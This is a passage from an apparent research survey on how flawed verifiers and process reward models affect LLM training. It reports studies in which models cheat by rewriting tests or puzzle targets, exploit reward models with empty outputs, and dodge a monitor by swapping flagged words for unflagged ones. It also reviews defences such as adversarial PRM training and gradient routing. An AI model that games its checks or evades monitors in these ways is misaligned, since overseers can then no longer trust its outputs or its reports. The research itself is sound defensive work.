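*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of serious harm from a small number of bad traces. In its number puzzle, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit two program files, one for its solution and one that tests the solution, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

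OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 traces for this task and occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every trace that passed the test, as an ordinary pipeline would. Of the 15,599 traces they kept, about 1.2% (roughly 190) involved cheating.

When eight models were trained directly with reinforcement learning, using the editable test as the reward, two learned to cheat. The other six were then trained to imitate the kept traces before the same reinforcement learning. This time, two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began cheating within 100 training steps. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of their outputs, while their ability to solve the puzzles deteriorated. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after imitating the traces.

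When the cheats were removed before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated after the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. This is strong evidence that the 190 traces caused the cheating in that model.

The share of cheats in a dataset seems to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on datasets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and it ended up cheating on about 80% of puzzles in all three cases. It had stayed below 20% after training on the main dataset, even though that dataset had 190 cheats among its 15,599 traces and the 5% dataset had only 100. If the same holds for false rules in mathematics, 3,400 copies of a rule in a dataset of 3.4 million traces could have less effect than the same number in a smaller dataset.

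Imitating cheats does not always lead a model to cheat later. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task, with demonstrations of which 10% were cheats, and added a learned adversarial reward during training. The model cheated very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward.

This evidence concerns a test harness, not a PRM. Rewriting a test is a short, obvious trick that earns the full reward every time. Exploiting a PRM's errors usually earns reward less reliably, and a student may need to learn a whole style of writing to do it. The closest parallel would be a trace that says only "Thank you.", which earned a high PRM score in Cheng and colleagues' runs. If a filter let such traces through and the same PRM later supplied the reward, the conditions would resemble those of the number puzzle.

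### Rewarding a model's own mistakes

Errors in the ground truth introduce a different kind of flaw. If the answer key for the price problem gave 80, an answer checker would reward the trace in which a 25% fall cancels a 25% rise and reject the sound one. Earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning works well despite such errors, even when every answer in the key is wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "wrong" answers behind that claim were right. The dataset consisted of answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed a check against the answer key. Some had failed only because the problem had several valid answers or the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems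 with wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on those answers. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The wrong answers were the model's own, so it could reproduce them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than when it was trained on correct answers, while its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems after training than before. On AIME problems, its traces averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct answers.

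Human mistakes also had this effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang did not test PRMs. A PRM that overrates mistakes the policy already makes would create a similar loop. That loop would probably be weaker unless the PRM also rejected the correct alternative, because in Zhu and Kang's 100% condition a correct answer never earned a reward.

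### Do these results conflict?

The two sides conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different flaws and different kinds of training.

Random digits cannot teach a false rule, because "1 + 1 = 3" in one trace and "1 + 1 = 7" in another push the student in different directions. The surrounding text still shows how to organise a solution. By contrast, the cheats in the number puzzle and the model's own wrong answers repeatedly push the student in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi use a similar distinction to reconcile studies of noisy rewards, where random flips did much less damage than wrong answers that followed the model's own errors.

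Random errors in the reward are harmless only while correct answers are still rewarded more often than wrong ones. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference answer with a random whole number, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This fits the theory of Rad and colleagues, because correct answers almost never earned a reward and so were accepted no more often than wrong ones.

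A systematic error can also do little harm if the policy cannot exploit it. Gupta and Joshi list a run in which weak software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on unseen problems by only 0.2. Such flaws could remain in a dataset without much effect on the student's answers.

The biggest difference appears after imitation, during reinforcement learning. The models in the number puzzle cheated on almost no puzzles when reinforcement learning began, so a test at that stage would have found nothing wrong. Cheating also rose on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model flagged 3% as cheating after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. The cheating took a new form there, mostly copying expected outputs from the visible tests.

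The fine-tuning experiments with damaged mathematics traces only trained students to imitate those traces. The small drops in performance therefore don't show that a student would be safe from larger ones if it were then trained on a reward that its flawed traces can exploit.

### Flaws as stepping stones

Until a policy can solve a problem soundly, a trace that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning (a "flawed positive") may still help it, because the trace may contain a useful idea. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and treating flawed positives as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME24 rose more slowly at first than with an ordinary answer check, but finished higher.

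With the ordinary reward, the policy's accuracy improved throughout training, but the share of its correct-answer traces with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

FAPO therefore gives a sound trace with the right answer a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a zero changes as the policy improves. Suppose a group has eight traces, two of them flawed positives:

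| Sound traces | Wrong answers | Average reward | Advantage of a flawed positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.71 |

Training makes the flawed positives more likely in the first group and less likely in the last. More generally, if the penalty for a flaw is λ, the switch happens when the ratio of sound traces to wrong answers reaches

2/λ − 1

Ding and colleagues chose λ = 1, so the switch happens when sound traces and wrong answers are equally common. Each problem switches at its own time, without a schedule.

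FAPO detects flaws with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to locate the first wrong step in a trace. The model's reward falls as the distance between its predicted step and the labelled one grows, which discourages guessing that a trace is flawed without locating the error. Policies trained with FAPO produced fewer flawed positives and scored higher on two AIME sets and a science benchmark at nearly every checkpoint.

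The evidence for the early benefit is weaker than that for the later harm, because it comes from the opening part of a training curve on 30 problems. The flaw labels also came from another model, Qwen3-32B, so a flaw it misses is likely to keep its full reward throughout training.

### Learning to recover from a wrong step

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on problems whose prompts sometimes included a wrong first step of the solution. They rewarded only a correct final answer, so the model usually received no reward if it repeated the mistake as it continued the solution. Ordinary imitation training, by contrast, makes the model more likely to produce the wrong step.

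The policies trained with and without the wrong steps each solved 41% of normal problems. On problems that began with a wrong step, the policy trained with wrong steps solved 24%, compared with 19% for the other policy and 20% for the untrained model. The test had only 100 problems, so the 5-point difference between the policies could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that models need help with such recovery. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models a wrong solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 points lower than when the models started from scratch, though the strongest models lost much less. In a number puzzle, attempts made after seeing the wrong solution also resembled it more closely than attempts made from scratch. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove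 the effect.

This was a test of prompts and did not involve training, but it suggests that a flaw learned from a dataset can also affect later steps, because the student writes them with the flaw in its context. Traces that contain an error and its correction may be valuable for the same reason. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu and colleagues kept failed rounds in a session if a later round succeeded, and about 70% of the sessions they kept included such a repair. They did not test how the student would have done without those failures.

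### The loop between generator and verifier

The student often becomes the next generator. Its traces then pass through a verifier and train another student, so a small effect can build up over several rounds.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when selection keeps this process healthy. In their model, every example belongs to one of two classes, and the generator sometimes assigns the wrong one. A verifier keeps correct labels at rate t and wrong labels at rate a. As the amount of data grows without limit, the student's accuracy depends on whether the generator's error rate is above or below

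breakdown point = 1 / (1 + a/t)

The student becomes perfectly accurate below this point, where correct examples outnumber wrong ones after selection, and perfectly wrong above it. With t = 1 and a = 0.1, the generator can be wrong up to 91% of the time before the student fails. With the t/a ratio of 1.4 that Qwen-PRM-7B achieves on PRMBench, the limit is about 58%. In the earlier example of ten million traces, the dataset that is 21% flawed would produce an accurate student, and the one that is 56% flawed would not.

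Real reasoning has no such sharp boundary. With two classes, every wrong label supports the same wrong conclusion, but mistakes in a long solution can differ from one another. Feng and colleagues saw a more gradual change when they trained models to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. About 20% of the generator's answers were correct to within 1%. Students began to beat the generator once the verifier rejected roughly half of the wrong answers, which would leave only about a third of the kept answers correct. The errors were numerical and probably scattered around the true values.

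A PRM's mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of problem, so most traces for that kind of problem could be flawed even if flawed traces are rare in the dataset as a whole.

A stronger model does not always make a better verifier. In an experiment on news summaries, Llama-2 improved when trained on those of its own summaries that it assigned the highest probability. When Llama-3, which writes better summaries, chose among Llama-2's outputs instead, the result was about as good as choosing at random.

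*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the theory to repeated rounds of training, using linear regression. The influence of the original data fades, and the student converges to what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". Only an unbiased verifier gives lasting improvement. A slightly biased one can improve the student for several rounds before progress stops or reverses, and a strongly biased one makes the student worse.

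That analysis treats the verifier as a source of knowledge outside the generator, but a PRM is often much less separate. When Zhang and colleagues built their Monte Carlo PRMs, models from the Qwen Math family wrote the traces and completed them to produce the labels. The PRMs also started from the weights of two of those models. A flaw in the generator could therefore reach the next PRM through the traces, the labels or the starting weights.

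Checking answers during labelling stops some of these flaws. Suppose the generator has learned that a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%. Its continuations from that step now end at the wrong answer, 80, so the step gets a label of 0. Before the generator learned this error, two of eight continuations corrected it, which was enough for a hard label of 1. The worse generator gives the better label here because the label depends on the completer, a dependence that Xie and colleagues describe.

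The check does not help with flaws that rarely change the answer. A generator that has learned to divide by x without confirming that x is not zero will usually still reach the right answer. Because its continuations succeed, the division step gets a label near 1, and the next PRM learns to accept it. If that PRM then selects the next training set, nothing in the loop trains the generator to rule out zero before dividing.

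Several policies have learned to exploit a PRM, but no published study appears to follow the whole chain from an exploited PRM, to the traces it selects, to a separate student trained on those traces. *Countdown-Code* covers the second half of that chain, with a faulty test in place of the PRM. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, list how to prevent models from inheriting hacking through distillation data as an open problem.

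## Which remedies work, and what does each leave open?

Most remedies for verifier errors have been tested against only one kind of error. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. One remedy in the survey corrects the policy's updates for a known rate of wrongly rejected answers. It raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. When the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates. Remedies for PRMs have similar gaps, so success against one kind of error is weak evidence that a remedy will work against others.

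### Consulting the PRM only when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from an answer check when every trace in a group is wrong, because every reward equals the average. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of writing eight wrong traces in a row. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares by only about 5 percentage points.

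VeriGate, their training method, uses the PRM only for such groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO with the answer check. If every answer is wrong, step j of a trace with K steps gets the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_K

To get the step's advantage, VeriGate subtracts the average of all such sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

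The table gives the policy's accuracy after training on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. "PRM product" means that each trace's reward was the product of its step scores.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| PRM product | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| PRM product, only when every answer is wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Step sums on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
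| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The GSM8K figures of 71.1% and 31.2% come from two separately trained policies, not from the start and end of a single declining run. The gap between them is large, and restricting the PRM to failed groups removed nearly all of it.

Using a PRM reduced accuracy far less in other settings. A 7-billion-parameter policy reached 92.0% on GSM8K with the PRM product and 92.3% with the answer check. When Math-Shepherd replaced the Qwen PRM, the small policy scored 36.2% on MATH-500 instead of 14.2%.

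VeriGate's gains are also smaller than they first appear. Agrawal, Liu and Huang report average improvements of about 20% for the small policy and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains, including one of 84% on AMC. In percentage points, the average gains over six benchmarks are 3.0 and 1.6.

VeriGate relies on the PRM for failed groups, in which every trace has a wrong answer. The PRM's scores are least useful there, since they matched correctness much less well on the hardest problems than on MATH-500. Even so, they helped when the answer check gave almost no signal. In a run on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had always failed, training with the answer check reached 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% for the PRM product and 68.0% for VeriGate.

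Agrawal, Liu and Huang also prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any change that shifts or rescales all the step sums in a group equally. GRPO has the same property for whole-trace rewards, but that did not protect the policy trained on the PRM product. A new trick usually appears in only some of a group's traces, so it raises their scores relative to the others.

Summing over steps could also bring back padding, but the small policy had little room to exploit this because its traces stopped at 512 tokens.

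VeriGate also doesn't address flawed positives. Suppose seven traces for the price problem answer 80 and the eighth computes 80 − 5 = 75. The answer check rewards the eighth because 75 is correct, even though its reasoning is flawed, and the PRM score doesn't affect the reward. PROF addresses this by using PRM scores to choose among traces with correct answers, but both methods need trusted answers.

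### Training the PRM against an adversary

A PRM that learns from a fixed dataset may miss errors that the dataset does not contain. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, made training a game between two models. A *generator* takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it, trying to introduce an error that the PRM will accept. The PRM tries to classify the result correctly. The payoffs are:

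| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only when it writes a wrong step that the PRM accepts as correct, and is penalised if the step contains no error. Training switches between the generator and the PRM every five updates. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct reference steps. The rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of errors.

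In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated the probability of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the unweighted average, 1/4. Because the first roll is odd with probability 1/3, the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

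Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. The proof concerns probabilities over possible steps, and they do not claim that training the networks finds this equilibrium.

They then used the resulting PRM, APRM, to guide four solvers on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest PRM baseline, but a simple average of the benchmark scores they list gives a gain of 2.3. As a reward, APRM raised Gemma-3-12B's score on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for an answer reward and 83.0% for the baseline PRM.

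APRM's training game depends on a rule-based judge that compares each rewritten step with the reference step, so it needs full reference solutions as well as final answers. The judge checks symbols, numbers, units and illegal operations. It also requires the rewritten step to be similar in meaning to the original and between half and twice as long. These limits exclude empty openings such as "Thank you", which policies have used to exploit PRMs, so APRM never learns to reject them.

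APRM also missed cases where a solver applied a theorem without checking its conditions, an error similar to the most common flaw that annotators found in the study by Mang and colleagues. In one case, a solver applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Such steps are hard to label correctly even by hand. Juneja and colleagues comment that this series converges conditionally, but it diverges. The terms from n = k² to n = (k + 1)² − 1 share a sign and add up to about 2 in absolute value, so the partial sums never settle.

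### Updating the PRM with the policy's own traces

PRIME, a method that Gupta and Joshi cover, keeps training the PRM on the traces the policy is currently writing. Its PRM is a language model, and the reward for each token is

β log[π_PRM(token) / π_ref(token)]

In PRIME, a token's reward is positive if the PRM gives the token a higher probability than a fixed reference model does. Training adjusts the PRM so that the sum of these rewards over a whole trace predicts whether the answer passes the check. Each batch of traces can therefore update the PRM without step labels. PRIME's experiments showed that a PRM becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning proceeds if it is not updated.

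The updates still depend on trusted answers, and they cannot correct errors that leave the final answer correct. The trace that computes 80 − 5 = 75 counts as a success, so updating on it raises the PRM's score for the false rule.

In one study in the survey, researchers instead searched for short outputs that fooled language-model judges and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. During later reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a fresh search still found outputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

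### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

An off-the-shelf reasoning model can check steps without PRM training, but Khalifa and colleagues found such judges unreliable. Changing a few words in the instructions could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many checks produced no usable verdict because the judge repeated itself or started solving the problem from scratch.

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues sampled written checks from an open reasoning model and kept 1,000 whose verdicts on every step matched the human labels in PRM800K. This took about 8,000 step labels. The resulting 14-billion-parameter PRM beat a discriminative PRM built on the same model and trained on 712,000 labels, by 8 points on a set of science questions and 4.5 on programming problems, although both PRMs were trained only on mathematics.

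This filter has a similar weakness to an answer check. It compares only verdicts, so a check that correctly rejects a step can pass even if its reason is invented. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some of these spurious checks may remain.

The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses this problem by judging whether the errors the verifier reports are real and justify its score. It is better suited to removing false criticisms than to finding missed errors, because it cannot examine a criticism that the verifier never made. For example, if the verifier accepts "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" without comment, the meta-verifier has no criticism to check.

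ThinkPRM's tests covered error detection, selection and guided search, but not training a policy against the PRM. Fine-tuning a generative verifier can make it both more accurate and easier to exploit, as Huang and colleagues found with their answer verifier. Written checks also take a lot of compute. ThinkPRM typically uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per trace, so checking ten million traces would take 10 to 50 billion tokens.

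### Steps that a program can check

Some intermediate claims do not need a learned verifier at all. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their method *verifiable process supervision*, or VPS. They first fine-tune a policy on synthetic traces with a fixed format, so that a program can find each claim without interpreting free text. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

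R = format reward + answer reward + λ Σ wₖrₖ

where rₖ is the score for one kind of claim and wₖ is its weight. Weights rise for kinds of claim that the policy still gets wrong and fall for those it has mastered.

The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Final answer matches the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
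| Fine-tuning, then answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

When trained on the answer reward alone, the policy got many more answers right, but its answers matched its own working less often. VPS avoided this decline without losing accuracy.

The effect was larger in chess, where an engine can check claims about a position. After fine-tuning, 97.8% of the moves R1-Distill-Llama-8B chose were the ones it had given the highest chance of winning. This rate fell to 31.2% after reinforcement learning on move quality alone, but it was 98.5% after training with VPS. Models trained either way found the best move about equally often.

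In chess, Kim and colleagues saw no sign that the policy made fewer claims, which might have protected its score. With VPS, the number of different moves Qwen3-8B analysed per position rose from 2.2 after fine-tuning to nearly three, while the answer reward alone lowered it to 1.65.

A rule-based check covers only the claims it was written to check. The trace with the false claim "A fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" would pass both GSM8K checks, because that claim contains no calculation to check, and "80 − 5 = 75" is correct arithmetic and matches the final answer. The reported improvement was also measured with the same kinds of check that supplied the reward, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the reasoning.

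Formal proof checkers check every step, but only after someone has translated the problem into formal language. Lean, one such checker, verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove.

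### Planting an error at a known step

Rules can also produce training data for a learned PRM. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They change one step, then recompute everything after it as if the changed step were true. For most error types, the prover also confirms that the changed step does not follow from the earlier ones. Finally, a language model turns both chains into ordinary text.

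In the price problem, the method could replace "a fall of 25% leaves 75% of the price" with "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" and change the answer to 80. The first error would be at the second step because the method put it there, whereas a Monte Carlo label would depend on the completer. The two versions also share the steps before the error, so they could form the kind of pair that PRISM uses.

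On seven logical reasoning benchmarks, PRMs trained on this data selected one of eight solutions to each problem. The average score rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best comparison models reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage for Qwen is small.

Transfer to mathematics was weak. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 synthetic examples raised its F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, still far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels. Chi and Wang note that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning. They tested the PRMs on selection and error detection but did not use them as rewards.

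### Confining detected hacks to removable parameters

A penalty for detected hacking can teach a policy to hack in ways that the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small model that answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor flagged the first three words but not the fourth. When training penalised flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently.

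The GRAFT method leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parameters each trace updates. It adds two sets of parameters, called *adapters*, to a frozen model. A trace normally updates both adapters, but if the monitor flags it, it updates only the one that the developers will later remove. GRAFT also trains the model with the removable adapter switched off, usually on separate tasks where hacking is impossible, so that the remaining adapter learns to work alone.

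Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, with a monitor that detected only one trick, rewriting the tests so that everything passed. Under a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped using that trick but removed a rule of the puzzle in about 26% of traces. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the model rewrote the test in up to 38% of traces during training. After the researchers removed one of the two adapters, the model hardly hacked, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both adapters learned from every trace, removing one left a hack rate of about 22%, so routing traces between the adapters mattered.

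Hacks that the monitor could not detect also stayed rare, because the policy was already earning high rewards from detectable hacks and finding others would have added little reward. This explanation does not apply to imitation, where the dataset is fixed. In that setting, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on software traces, half of which contained hacks, with labels for only a fifth of those hacks. When explicitly asked to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model cheated on none, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that request, hacking was low under most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

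The evidence is limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement-learning runs used single-turn tasks, rule-based monitors and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter test included only one training run per method. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where a penalty was known to backfire.

GRAFT can fail if the removable adapter learns something useful, or if what it learns about detected hacks does not carry over to undetected ones. If the full policy produces only hacks, there are no sound traces to reinforce. In two of six toy tasks, skipping the training that is done with the adapter switched off reduced useful performance to nearly zero.

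GRAFT has not been tested with a PRM as the reward. A simple monitor could flag empty outputs or repeated steps, but a false mathematical rule that leads to the right answer would be much harder to detect. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that uses no labelled examples and starts one adapter in a direction associated with hacking. This version suppressed about 63% of hacking, less than methods that use labels.

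### Noticing exploitation before the traces become data

The most direct warning is a rising PRM score without a matching rise in accuracy. Developers need some problems with trusted answers that they never use for rewards or selection. They can then record the PRM score and accuracy on these problems at every checkpoint, and stop collecting traces when the two diverge. To catch flawed positives, whose final answers are correct, they also have to check the reasoning.

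Using trusted answers only to monitor training does not remove the incentive to exploit the PRM, and using them occasionally as rewards may not be enough. In planted-error experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. When this happened every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required the perfect checker every two steps. PURE stayed stable with trusted answers for only a tenth of its problems, so the amount needed probably depends on the error.

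When answers are unavailable, a second PRM can help detect whether a policy has adapted to the PRM it was trained on. Agrawal, Liu and Huang scored the policy trained on the PRM product with both its training PRM and Math-Shepherd. It averaged 0.51 on the first and 0.03 on the second, while the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The larger gap suggests that the first policy had adapted to its training PRM. Agreement between PRMs offers only limited reassurance, because two learned verifiers can share a weakness. In one study in the survey, a policy trained against a reasoning judge also learned to get undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge meant to measure its real quality.

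The verifier's error rates also need to be measured again as the policy changes, because an audit before training would miss later changes in them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

Suppose auditors read 150 randomly chosen traces from the latest policy and find that 105 are flawed. If the PRM accepts 10% of the flawed traces, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the acceptance rate is clearly well below 50%. The sample must be drawn before the PRM filters the traces, because a sample of accepted traces can show how many are flawed but not what share of flawed traces the PRM accepts. Auditors should also read a separate sample of the highest-scoring traces, since best-of-N selection will favour those.

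Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make such failures easier to see. It asks researchers to report:

- the verifier's version and settings, and its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based verifier
- a trusted reward alongside the training reward, for both the final checkpoint and the best one
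- results from several runs and more than one model family, with random rewards as a comparison

The comparison with random rewards is necessary because accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information. In one study, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show similar gains, and Qwen's earlier exposure to the test problems may explain part of its improvement. A higher benchmark score after training on PRM rewards is therefore not enough to show that the PRM was accurate.

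For training data, the protocol recommends using audited reference labels and filtering on the true reward instead of the verifier's proxy. Developers can first look for problems on which the verifier repeatedly fails. In the study of weak software tests, an audit of 16 attempts per task predicted where training would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. A similar audit of a PRM would group accepted traces by problem and look for repeated false rules.
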